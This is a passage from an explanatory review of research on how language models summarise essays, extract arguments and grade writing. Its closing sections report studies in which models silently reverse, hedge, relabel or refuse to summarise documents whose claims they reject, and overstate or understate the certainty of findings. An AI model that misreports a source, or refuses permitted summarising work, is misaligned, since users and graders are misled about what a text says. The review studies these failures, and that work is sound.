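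The task was also easier than the one most users set, because people who paste an essay into a chatbot don't usually supply the question it answers, so the model has to work that out too. These essays also contained little besides argument. Gemini classified 71.5% of the paragraphs in the human-written New York Times essays as argumentation, and the rest as explanation, narration or description.

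Gemini may miss more of the reasons in longer essays. In the subsets that Kim and colleagues compared in detail, it extracted an average of 4.6 sub-arguments from each New York Times essay and 5.2 from each Boston Review essay, although the Boston Review essays are about three times as long. Perhaps the Boston Review writers spend more words on each reason. But Gemini may also tend to return about five items whatever the length, in which case it could miss many of the reasons in a 5,000-word essay. Kim and colleagues don't report separate results for the longer essays in their check.

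A list of sub-arguments gives the decisive evidence and a passing qualification one line each, so identifying the core argument also requires choosing the reasons that the case depends on. Nobody checked that step. A related task proved hard for people. Two of the researchers labelled 83 paragraphs by their role in the essay, such as thesis, support, concession or rebuttal, and chose exactly the same labels for only 54% of them (a kappa of 0.49). Gemini matched the labels they settled on for 51%.

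The reasons don't determine the claim either. In two of the model-written essays about child labour, the writer warns that a ban can push children into more dangerous informal work. But the writer concludes in one essay that Western labour standards should apply everywhere, and in the other that they should not.

### When two arguments count as the same

To count how many writers shared an argument, Kim and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when two one-sentence statements match. Comparing a model's version of a thesis with a human reader's requires the same kind of rule. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash give each pair of arguments from the same debate one of four labels. The invented examples here are each compared with "Mill Road should stay open on Sundays because that is its busiest day".

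| Label | What the two arguments share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same central position in different words | "The council should not close Mill Road on Sunday, when most people use it" |
| Strong overlap | The same core proposal, with something added | "Mill Road should stay open on Sundays and hire more staff for them" |
| Weak overlap | The same general stance, but a different central proposal | "The council should protect readers by opening a second library" |
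| Different | Only the question | "Mill Road should close on Sundays because staff cost more then" |

Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same label for 72 pairs, a kappa of 0.61. When Kim and colleagues merged the top two labels into "substantially overlapping" and the bottom two into "not substantially overlapping", agreement rose to 90 pairs and kappa to 0.80. So 18 of the 28 disagreements were about the degree of overlap, not whether it was substantial. With the merged labels, Gemini agreed with each researcher on 93 pairs, slightly more often than the two researchers agreed with each other.

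A model can therefore do this part of the scoring about as reliably as a person, at least for single sentences, but the two-way rule loses some detail. One pair that counts as a match is about sustainable fishing. The first writer calls for transparency, science-based regulation and a shift to species that can be caught with less damage. The second also wants people to eat different fish, but dismisses the eco-labels on popular species as flawed. If that criticism is the second writer's main contribution, a summary could omit it and still pass. The four labels are more informative for an essay whose original point is a qualification, even though their kappa is lower.

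Kim and colleagues used the two-way rule to measure how often an argument was unique, meaning that nothing else in its group substantially overlapped it. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so they calculated the probability that an argument would have no match in a random sample of fixed size. For an argument with *d* matches in a group of *n*, and a sample of *m* that includes it, the probability is:

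C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of nine writers shares a thesis with one other, the probability that the writer's thesis is unique in a sample of five is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5. A group's unique rate is the average of this probability over the group.

In the New York Times debates, the unique rate was 65.3% for human main arguments and 3.4% for those of models given only the question. The Boston Review figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models but only two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility.

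### Different grades for the same argument

Kim and colleagues also used the overlap labels to compare how evaluators grade human and model essays that argue for the same thing. They found 550 pairs, from 140 debates, in which a human essay and a model essay had equivalent main arguments. Six automatic evaluators graded the full essays, and five of them also graded the extracted one-sentence claims.

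Three of the six evaluators were LLM judges running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model. One judge scored argument quality by rating each text from 1 to 3 on the 15 dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy and averaging the ratings. The other three evaluators were reward models, which are trained on people's choices between responses and give each text a single score.

| Evaluator | Type | Favoured the model's bare claim | Favoured the model's full essay |
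|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | LLM judge, 15 dimensions | 62.7% | 96.2% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge, general helpfulness and depth | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| WildBench | LLM judge, checklist for each debate | Not tested | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Reward model, general preferences | 84.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model, general preferences | 77.5% | 100% |
| Writing reward model | Reward model, creative writing | 55.0% (not significant) | 50.7% (not significant) |

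These percentages are shares of debates, so although the argument-quality judge favoured the model's side overall in 96.2% of them, it may have preferred the human essay in some individual pairs. The figure also doesn't show how large the difference in scores was. The 62.7% for bare claims should be read with more caution, because several of the 15 dimensions, such as arrangement, hardly apply to one sentence.

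One possible explanation is that the model essays develop the point better. The rise from 62.7% to 96.2% fits this, since a bare claim has no room for reasons. Models can also argue very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them for an average of eight hours' preparation. The AI still outdid them by 4.6 percentage points on the study's measure of persuasion, though that measure doesn't assess whether the arguments were cogent.

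The rise fits the other explanation, that evaluators reward polish, equally well, because one sentence leaves little room for polish either. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of wording by paraphrasing the human claims. Skywork then preferred the model's claim in 78% of debates, down from 84%, and MT-Bench in 78%, down from 87%, but ArmoRM's preference rose from 78% to 85%. Kim and colleagues suggest that evaluators may reward how models develop an argument. But a bare claim contains no development, and Gemini had already put both claims into its own words when it extracted them. Nobody paraphrased the full essays, where most evaluators' preference was strongest.

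Studies in which people and models judged the same texts suggest that the models' preferences owe more to polish than to better reasons. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between a human's and a model's description of the same item. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. Both descriptions drew on the same facts, so better reasons are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Żatuchin didn't detect models favouring their own writing over another model's. If the same is true of newer models, using a judge from a different company wouldn't remove the bias.

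LLM judges show a similar preference with longer texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and model stories about equally on most measures, but an LLM judge strongly favoured the models' stories. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to compare literature review drafts in their own fields. Human drafts beat AI drafts in 77% of matches, excluding ties. Existing LLM judges ranked the competitors quite differently from the experts, with a correlation of only 0.47.

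Skywork and ArmoRM, the two evaluators that favoured the models in every debate, may also be biased towards the styles of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models learn to favour the recognisable styles of language models whose responses are common in their training data.

Some evidence counts against the polish explanation. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an LLM judge showed no strong preference for human documents rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. But that judge was rating relevance to a search query, and style matters less for relevance than for essay quality. Kim and colleagues' writing reward model is also evidence against the polish explanation, since a model trained to recognise good writing might be expected to like polished essays. But it was small and had learned from creative writing, so it may not recognise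 what makes an opinion essay good.

Human readers disagree about polish too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers compared passages by expert writers and AI. When the researchers produced the AI passages by prompting alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. A judge that favours polish may therefore agree with many readers but disagree with the trained ones.

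Polished prose probably explains a good part of the 96.2%, but how much is unknown because Kim and colleagues didn't have people grade the essays. They say they measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality. Until someone compares human grades with an LLM judge's, the judge's scores are a poor basis for ranking a person's essay against one that a model wrote or polished.

### Grading an unusual thesis

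Writers with an unusual thesis may be at a disadvantage even when all the essays are by people. Kim and colleagues compared human essays that shared a main argument with another writer in the same debate with human essays whose main argument was unique. In the 102 debates they used, Skywork favoured the shared arguments in 74.7%, WildBench in 70.3%, ArmoRM in 67.0%, MT-Bench in 64.3% and the argument-quality judge in 62.0%. The writing reward model's 59.3% was not statistically significant. The evaluators showed much the same preference among essays written by models.

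The style of model prose can't explain a preference between two human essays. The supporting paragraphs don't fully explain it either, since Skywork and ArmoRM still favoured the shared arguments when given only the extracted claims.

This may not be a bias. Several writers may make the same argument because it is strong, and Kim and colleagues didn't match the shared and unique arguments for quality. Some unusual theses also answer the question indirectly. In the cleanliness debate, one writer argued that rigid control in suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting that life is messy. An evaluator could reasonably find this less relevant than a plain yes or no, though an essayist might consider changing the subject to be the essay's main purpose.

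Familiarity may also affect the grade. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which LLM judges favoured text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. It also describes a "typicality bias" towards familiar text in the human preferences used for training. An unusual thesis is likely to produce less predictable sentences, so it could lose marks even if its reasons are sound.

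The handicap for unusual arguments is moderate, and in many debates they did as well or better. But an overall score can't show whether an essay lost marks because its reasons were weak or its thesis was unfamiliar. A writer who gets a low grade for an original essay can ask the judge which premise fails, and has reason to doubt the grade if the judge can't name one.

### Guessing a writer's reasons

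Kim and colleagues also tested whether models given a writer's thesis can supply the reasons for it. They gave each model the debate question, one human writer's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of the writer's tone. The model then had to write the essay as that person would, without seeing the original.

They analysed 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had independently reached the same main argument. They used the unique rate again to measure how varied the supporting reasons were.

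| Essays in the group | Unique sub-arguments |
|---|---|
| Different human writers | 41.0% |
| Different models, given only the question | 9.1% |
| Different models, asked for varied essays | 22.9% |
| Different models, guided by the same writer | 6.8% |
| The same model, guided by different writers | 18.4% |

Different models gave nearly the same reasons when they received the same writer's profile. When one model was shown different writers' profiles, its reasons varied less than half as much as the writers' own. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage because the writers in each group shared a main argument, so their profiles differed mostly in biography and tone. The writers still gave different reasons, however.

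The profiles also did little to help models find the reasons people had used. Kim and colleagues checked each human writer's sub-arguments against all the essays a given model had written for that debate. Between 44% and 47% of the sub-arguments had a substantial match when the models had profiles, compared with 37% to 44% when the models had only the question.

Human writers tended to give specific reasons where models gave general, hedged ones. On cybersecurity, a person wrote that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patching, while MiniMax wrote that security failures create "significant externalities" for the public. Other people cited Hurricane Sandy or called for bicycle lanes physically separate from traffic. Claude used the phrase "research indicates" without naming the research.

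Kim and colleagues drew this contrast from essays by models that were given only the question. They used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the reasons, mostly without telling it which came from people. They didn't repeat the comparison for the guided essays, but the low variety of those essays suggests, without proving, that they have the same weakness.

Other evidence links models with hedging. On yes-or-no questions, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the essays by models given only the question. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model produced 68.9% more neutral essays than people without one.

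Results on guessing a writer's reasons are useful for judging extractions, though the two tasks differ. If a model can guess more than 40% of a writer's reasons without reading the essay, a plausible list of reasons is weak evidence that it read the essay carefully. A model told only that someone opposed closing the Mill Road library on Sundays would probably guess that working people need it at weekends. It would be much less likely to guess that the library has a door counter, so a scorer learns more from whether the counter appears in the list.

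## What summaries of long documents keep, lose and reorder

For texts longer than an opinion column, the closest well-studied task to stating the core argument is summarising, which also requires deciding what matters. A summary used to judge an argument needs faithfulness, meaning that it contains only what the source says, stated as strongly as the source states it. It also needs coverage, the share of the source's important points that it keeps. Researchers have tested summaries of novels, news, laws, court opinions and scientific papers for both. None of their datasets consists of rhetorical essays, so the results apply to essays only by analogy.

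### Whether models had solved summarising

Some researchers think language models have largely solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for that view before testing it. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) found that people preferred models' summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned news summaries from freelance writers, and raters judged models' summaries about as good. Other studies found that LLM judges also preferred models' summaries, and that these contained fewer statements unsupported by the source.

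Liu and colleagues see a weakness in each of three ways to evaluate summaries. An overall preference mixes how smoothly a summary reads with how much information it gives. LLM judges may favour their own writing, or favour a summary because of its position in the list. A check against the source alone counts accurate background information as an error, although human writers often add it on purpose.

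Their own study compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 in spring 2026. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as news, sets of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters saw the human summary and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (coverage of key information), faithfulness, coherence (organisation and readability) and conciseness, then ranked all six.

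Raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

The five models also acted as judges, and Liu and colleagues discarded each model's scores for its own summaries. The remaining judges favoured the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Their scores show a similar split, with the human lead much larger on content than on style:

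| Human lead over | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.38 | +0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.42 | +0.41 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.5 | +0.31 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

When Liu and colleagues put the self-scores back in, the human lead over GPT on coherence turned into a GPT lead of 0.13.

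A single preference vote could hide this split. Suppose a model's summary scores 0.4 points lower than a person's on informativeness and 0.2 higher on coherence. A rater who cares more than twice as much about coherence will prefer the model's version, and the vote won't show why. Such weighting may explain the earlier results, but Liu and colleagues' raters also preferred the human summaries overall. They ranked the summaries after scoring the four qualities separately, which may have drawn their attention to content. Asking a second group only for a preference would show whether scoring the qualities first changes which summaries raters prefer.

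The judges' verdict is also surprising because Kim and colleagues found that most automatic evaluators favoured essays written by models. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge of summaries can check the source for what is missing, while a judge of essays has no source to check and may give more weight to style. However, the two studies used different judges and instructions, and neither tested this explanation.

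Because the models might have seen the published human summaries in training, Liu and colleagues also paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI. With these, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. In a separate trial on 120 documents, they had the models list the three to five most important claims, with the evidence for each, before writing. The human win rate fell from 71% to 66% on informativeness and from 68% to 65% on faithfulness. Finding the argument first may help, but differences this small could be due to chance.

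### What counts as an unfaithful summary

The raters judged human summaries more accurate than the models', and human summaries also scored higher on automatic fact-checks, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These checks split a summary into single claims and compare each with both the source and the web. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the source as evidence, human summaries still scored higher on four datasets, but on the research papers they scored 0.69 and the models' averaged 0.74. The human writers had explained the science using facts that weren't in the papers.

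Liu and colleagues consider the stricter check unfair to people, which is a reasonable objection for science news. But the stricter check is better for isolating an argument. If a summary adds a true fact that the essayist never mentioned, a grader will credit the essayist with somebody else's reason.

Deciding what is unfaithful can be difficult even with a short text. Liu and colleagues asked the five models for abstracts of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* itself and counted eight errors, several of them wrong details such as eight language measures instead of seven. They also counted as an error Gemini's statement that self-scoring mainly raised the models' marks for informativeness and faithfulness, because the paper concludes that it mainly affected coherence and conciseness. But in the paper's figures, the human lead shrank most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points, compared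 with 0.08 on coherence. Liu and colleagues had based their conclusion on the cases where the lead switched between humans and models. Gemini's statement was wrong about their conclusion but was a defensible reading of their numbers.

### How much of an argument survives

A summary can be accurate and still omit most of the reasons. Elaraby and Litman (2025) measured this in *ARC*, using court opinions and computer graphics papers in which annotators had already marked the parts of the argument. These parts were the legal issue, the reasons for the decision and the conclusion in the opinions, and the writers' own claims, background claims and data in the papers.

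Their measure, Argument Representation Coverage, works in four steps:

1. Take the parts of the argument that belong in a summary.
2. Have GPT-4o split each part into single facts.
3. Have an LLM judge decide whether the summary covers each fact, omits it or gets it wrong.
4. Work out the share of facts covered in each part, and average those shares.

Suppose the key for the library passage contains the main claim, which is one fact, and the door-counter premise, which is two: Sundays drew more visitors than any other two days combined, and the figures came from the library's own counter. A summary reads: "Mill Road should stay open on Sundays, when it has more visitors than on any other two days combined." It covers the whole claim and half of the premise:

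ARC score = (1/1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75

The score weights every part equally, so a summary that gave the premise in full but left out the claim would score 0.50, the same as one that gave only the claim.

Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open models from 2024, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked each for a summary as long as a human one, without saying what to include. GPT-4o did the judging for these figures:

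| | Court opinions | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 4,382 | 6,505 |
| Share of the text that is argument | 8% | 74% |
| Human summaries | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Best model | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Weakest model | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The human score of 0.99 on the legal opinions is not a fair target, because the answer key came from the arguments in those same human summaries. For the papers, the key came from separate ratings of each sentence's importance, and the best model nearly matched the human writers. Still, the best model left out about a third of what the human summaries of the opinions contained. An essay full of stories resembles the opinions more than the papers, because its argument may take up only a small share of the text.

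The models often left out parts of the argument but seldom misstated it. In the court opinions, the best model omitted 36% of the facts in the key and misstated 2%. Summaries kept conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman compared parts of similar length or in similar positions. A grader working from such a summary would see a claim with few reasons and might call the argument weak, even though the original included the reasons.

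Telling the models to focus on the key arguments hardly helped. Of the four models given this instruction, one improved from 0.68 to 0.70 on the opinions, another gained less than 0.01, and the other two got slightly worse. All four did worse on the scientific papers.

These results come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally kept more. A leading 2026 model would presumably keep more than these did, though Liu and colleagues' raters also found leading models' summaries less informative than those written by people.

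### Where in the document a point appears

Elaraby and Litman found that the eight models drew mainly on the beginning and end of a court opinion when summarizing it, while the human summaries showed no such preference. They measured this by searching each opinion for the sentences whose words best matched the summary.

Across all 1,049 opinions, summaries also covered less of the argument when its important parts came later on average, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.21 for the eight models. Position accounts for only about 2% to 5% of the variation in coverage. The true effect could be larger, because this kind of correlation measures a steady decline and can miss a dip in the middle. Position made little difference in the scientific papers, where human and model summaries drew on much the same places.

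A summary may therefore be more likely to keep a thesis saved for the last page than a decisive reason given halfway through. But different opinions contain different arguments, and writers don't place their points at random. Moving one paragraph within the same essay would be a cleaner test of the effect of position.

Longer documents also seem to widen the gap between people and models. Liu and colleagues divided their research papers into three groups by length. According to the LLM judges, people led models on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. The models' slight lead on coherence became a human lead of 0.13 for the longest papers.

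### Source order and digressions

Model summaries keep closer to the order of the source than human ones do. Liu and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the stretch of the source that shared the most words with it. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of sentences:

tau = (pairs in source order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A four-sentence summary of the library passage might mention the grandmother, the council's plan, the door counter and the main claim, in that order. All six pairs of sentences are then in source order, so tau is 1. If the summary opens with the main claim and keeps the other sentences in order, three pairs are in source order and three are reversed, so tau is 0. The second version is better for a reader who wants to know what the writer is arguing, because they can relate the other sentences to the claim as they read.

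Human summaries scored 0.03 to 0.19 lower than the models' on this measure, depending on the dataset. They were also shorter relative to the source, although raters found them more informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that people reorganise material by the logic of the story or argument, while models keep the order of the source.

The instructions explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues told the models to summarise novels in chronological order, and to describe papers and talks from the problem through to the significance, which is roughly the order such sources already follow. They set no target length for any dataset. The word matching may also have exaggerated the gap, because people used a more varied vocabulary, which makes it easier to match a sentence to the wrong place. But the pattern also appeared in the news summaries, where the instructions didn't specify an order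 and the source was a set of separate articles.

A summariser that follows the source's order is likely to give a two-page digression its own sentence without showing whether the argument needs it. Starting from the thesis would require working out what the story contributes to the argument. The summary might then omit the grandmother's coat and keep her six-day week, which supports the claim. This is an inference from how models order and compress other kinds of text, since neither study marked digressions or counted how many the summaries kept.

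Elaraby and Litman come closest to measuring how well summaries isolate an argument. Their main score measures only recall, so a summary full of asides could score well. They therefore also measured precision for 100 opinions. Two Qwen models each kept 64% of the important argument, but 12% of the facts in the larger model's summaries were not part of it, compared with 37% in the smaller model's. So models that preserve an argument equally well can differ greatly in how much other material they include. Some of that material may be useful background rather than digression.

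### When a qualified finding becomes a general one

A summary can keep the right point and still make it too broad. In Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, the test was whether models preserve the limits that scientists put on their conclusions. Ten models released up to early 2025 produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

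- described a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Their results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already contained a general conclusion, include these:

| Model | General conclusions, plain request | General conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
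| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee, a trial found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option and omitted the doses, the period and the placebo.

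When experts summarized full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other experts, and press officers might have been less careful.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study counts changes in wording rather than unjustified claims. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening, even where most readers would draw the same conclusion from both. He adds that readers often want a summary to do some interpreting. This is a reasonable defence of summaries meant to explain science, but it is weaker when the summary is used to grade an argument. The door counter's figures cover one library for one year. If a summary turned them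 into "libraries are busiest on Sundays", a grader could rightly call the evidence thin for that claim, but the writer never made it.

Grawitch also ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same broadening. He calls this result, from a single article, anecdotal.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of whether newer models change how certain a statement sounds. The models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers as newspaper copy, and an LLM judge compared the certainty of each version with that of the original.

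| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Newer models still alter the strength of claims, but not always in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening would also mislead a grader, because a cautious claim needs less support. The exact percentages are uncertain because human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, though the judge matched the raters' average view better than a typical rater did.

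Newspaper style may explain part of this, but the problem also appeared in summaries. Belem and colleagues had five smaller models process 500 academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Belem and colleagues consider these results preliminary because they haven't fully checked the judge on longer texts.

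More specific instructions helped somewhat. Across the five smaller models, telling them to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes went in both directions about equally.

Repeated rewriting can make claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A system that extracts an argument, rewords it and then condenses it can lose a "may" at any of these steps, much as Pirozelli and colleagues' system turned "could" into "would".

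Belem and colleagues also tested whether the models adjusted claims to fit their own beliefs. They found no meaningful correlation between how much a model agreed with a finding and how it changed the finding's stated certainty. But these were published scientific findings, which a model has little reason to reject, unlike a claim it believes to be false.

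## Summarising claims that the model believes to be false

A model "believes" a claim here only in the sense that its training leads it to treat the claim as true. Belem and colleagues' scientific findings gave models little to disagree with. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents they had strong reason to reject, and every model misreported some of them. If a model misreported an essay's thesis in the same way, a grader relying on its summary would assess the wrong argument.

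### One document, two claims

Zahraei and colleagues wrote document templates with a gap for the claim, then filled each template once with a claim that models accept and once with a claim that they reject. The rest of the document stayed the same. One pair of claims was that infants should sleep on their backs and that they should sleep on their stomachs. Another was that the Earth orbits the Sun and that the Sun orbits the Earth.

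The documents average 264 words, imitate institutional reports and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In 386 of the 940 pairs, the rejected claim is health misinformation, false science or a stereotype about a group. Another 248 pairs concern plain facts and mathematics, and 306 concern contested questions of history, morality, politics and science.

The study covered 22 model versions from eight families, mostly small or medium-sized open models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024. Each model had to summarise each document in one sentence. An LLM judge then decided whether the summary was faithful, and in a sample of 100, its verdicts always matched the majority of five human annotators.

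The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = faithfulness rate on accepted claims − faithfulness rate on rejected claims

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with accepted claims and 66.7% of those with rejected claims, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, Claude reported only the accepted version faithfully in 311 and only the rejected version in 7. The difference, 304 pairs, is 32.3% of the total. A model that reported both versions equally well, or equally badly, would have a gap of zero.

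The judge sorted summaries into eight kinds. The invented examples below summarise a document that says a large study has confirmed that reading in dim light permanently damages eyesight. Eye doctors generally consider this claim a myth.

| Kind of output | Invented example | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that reading in dim light permanently damages eyesight." | Yes |
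| Faithful report with a separate disclaimer | "A large study confirmed that reading in dim light permanently damages eyesight. [Note: eye doctors generally reject this.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that reading in dim light damages eyesight." | No |
| Evaluative label | "A study promotes the debunked idea that reading in dim light damages eyesight." | No |
| Appended correction | "A study found that reading in dim light damages eyesight. However, it causes only temporary strain." | No |
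| Recasting | "This parody of a scientific report pokes fun at worries about reading in dim light." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document because it contains medical misinformation." | No |
| Silent reversal | "A large study confirmed that reading in dim light does no lasting harm." | No |

A summary misleads most when it silently reverses a claim, because the reader thinks the document says the opposite of what it does and has no reason to check. A disclaimer and an appended correction differ little, since both tell the reader what the document claims and that the model disagrees, yet one counts as a success and the other as a failure.

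### Larger models and preference training

Every model had a gap when asked directly for a summary, ranging from 3.8 points for a version of Tulu 3 8B trained without safety data to 32.3 points for Claude. In all five open families, the final version of the larger model had a wider gap than the final version of the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points at 70 billion.

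Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. Comparisons within model families support this, but comparisons between families support it less, since DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of 15.8 points, about half that of the much smaller Tulu 3 70B. Their follow-up experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced no usable outputs, so the results don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

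Size matters less than what happens after a model's initial training. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers. Many then use preference training, which shows the model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. For two families, Zahraei and colleagues could test the versions saved after each stage:

| Model | Gap after imitation | Gap after preference training | Gap in the final version |
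|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

After imitation alone, the larger Tulu model had the smaller gap, so size by itself doesn't produce the problem.

Preference training also made the failures harder to notice. On the documents containing misinformation and stereotypes, Tulu 3 70B's silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

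Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the training data marks faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse response. To test the role of safety training, they trained their own 8B models with and without the safety examples. Removing those examples cut the gap on misinformation and stereotypes from 40.4 points to 32.9 after preference training. They call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics, but about four fifths of the gap remained without the safety examples. On facts and mathematics, removing the examples widened the gap from 20.8 points to 25.0.

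A general preference for true statements may explain more of the gap than safety training does. Zahraei and colleagues tested the reward model released with Tulu 3, which scores responses during training, on pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics and 78.6% on misinformation and stereotypes, but only 23.1% on simple factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. That preference is usually useful, but it works against a model that has to summarise a mistaken essay faithfully.

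The effect of the training can be partly reversed. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference stage for Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. They didn't measure whether the retrained model was less safe in other ways.

### Contested topics

Models did far better on the kind of claim that essays usually make. When asked directly for a summary, every model was at least 86.6% faithful to the rejected claims on contested topics, and every gap was within 5 points of zero. The three best-known models show how much the topic matters:

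| Topic of the rejected claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, morality, politics, open science | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Health and science misinformation | 87.5% | 64.4% | 76.9% |
| Simple facts | 73.1% | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics | 64.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Stereotypes about groups | 25.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% |

Zahraei and colleagues explain the top row by saying that models have no confident belief about contested questions. That is plausible for a claim such as "sex education in schools should be abstinence-only", but the same group includes documents asserting that slavery gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection, and that the Armenian genocide is a disputed claim exaggerated for political purposes. Models presumably reject these claims. Claude misreported only five of the 306 documents, so it must have reported most such claims as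 written. This is more encouraging than it would be if models had no confident belief about any of the claims.

The test was easier than summarising an essay in some respects. Each template states its claim in three places, so the claim is easy to find, and the judge checks only that claim. A summary could pass even if it left out the writer's reasons or understated the writer's position.

Two studies of news suggest that some of that force disappears. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries were less slanted than the original articles and took weaker stances towards the American parties. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues had nine models summarise articles under several instructions, including one to be faithful, and found that the summaries generally drifted towards centrist framing.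 News readers may welcome this, but the slant of an opinion essay may be the writer's position.

### Asking for reasoning first

Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. This widened the gap in 17 of the 22 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, where it grew from 26.1 points to 40.7. The gap narrowed in four versions of Tulu 3, in one case from 31.2 points to 26.1.

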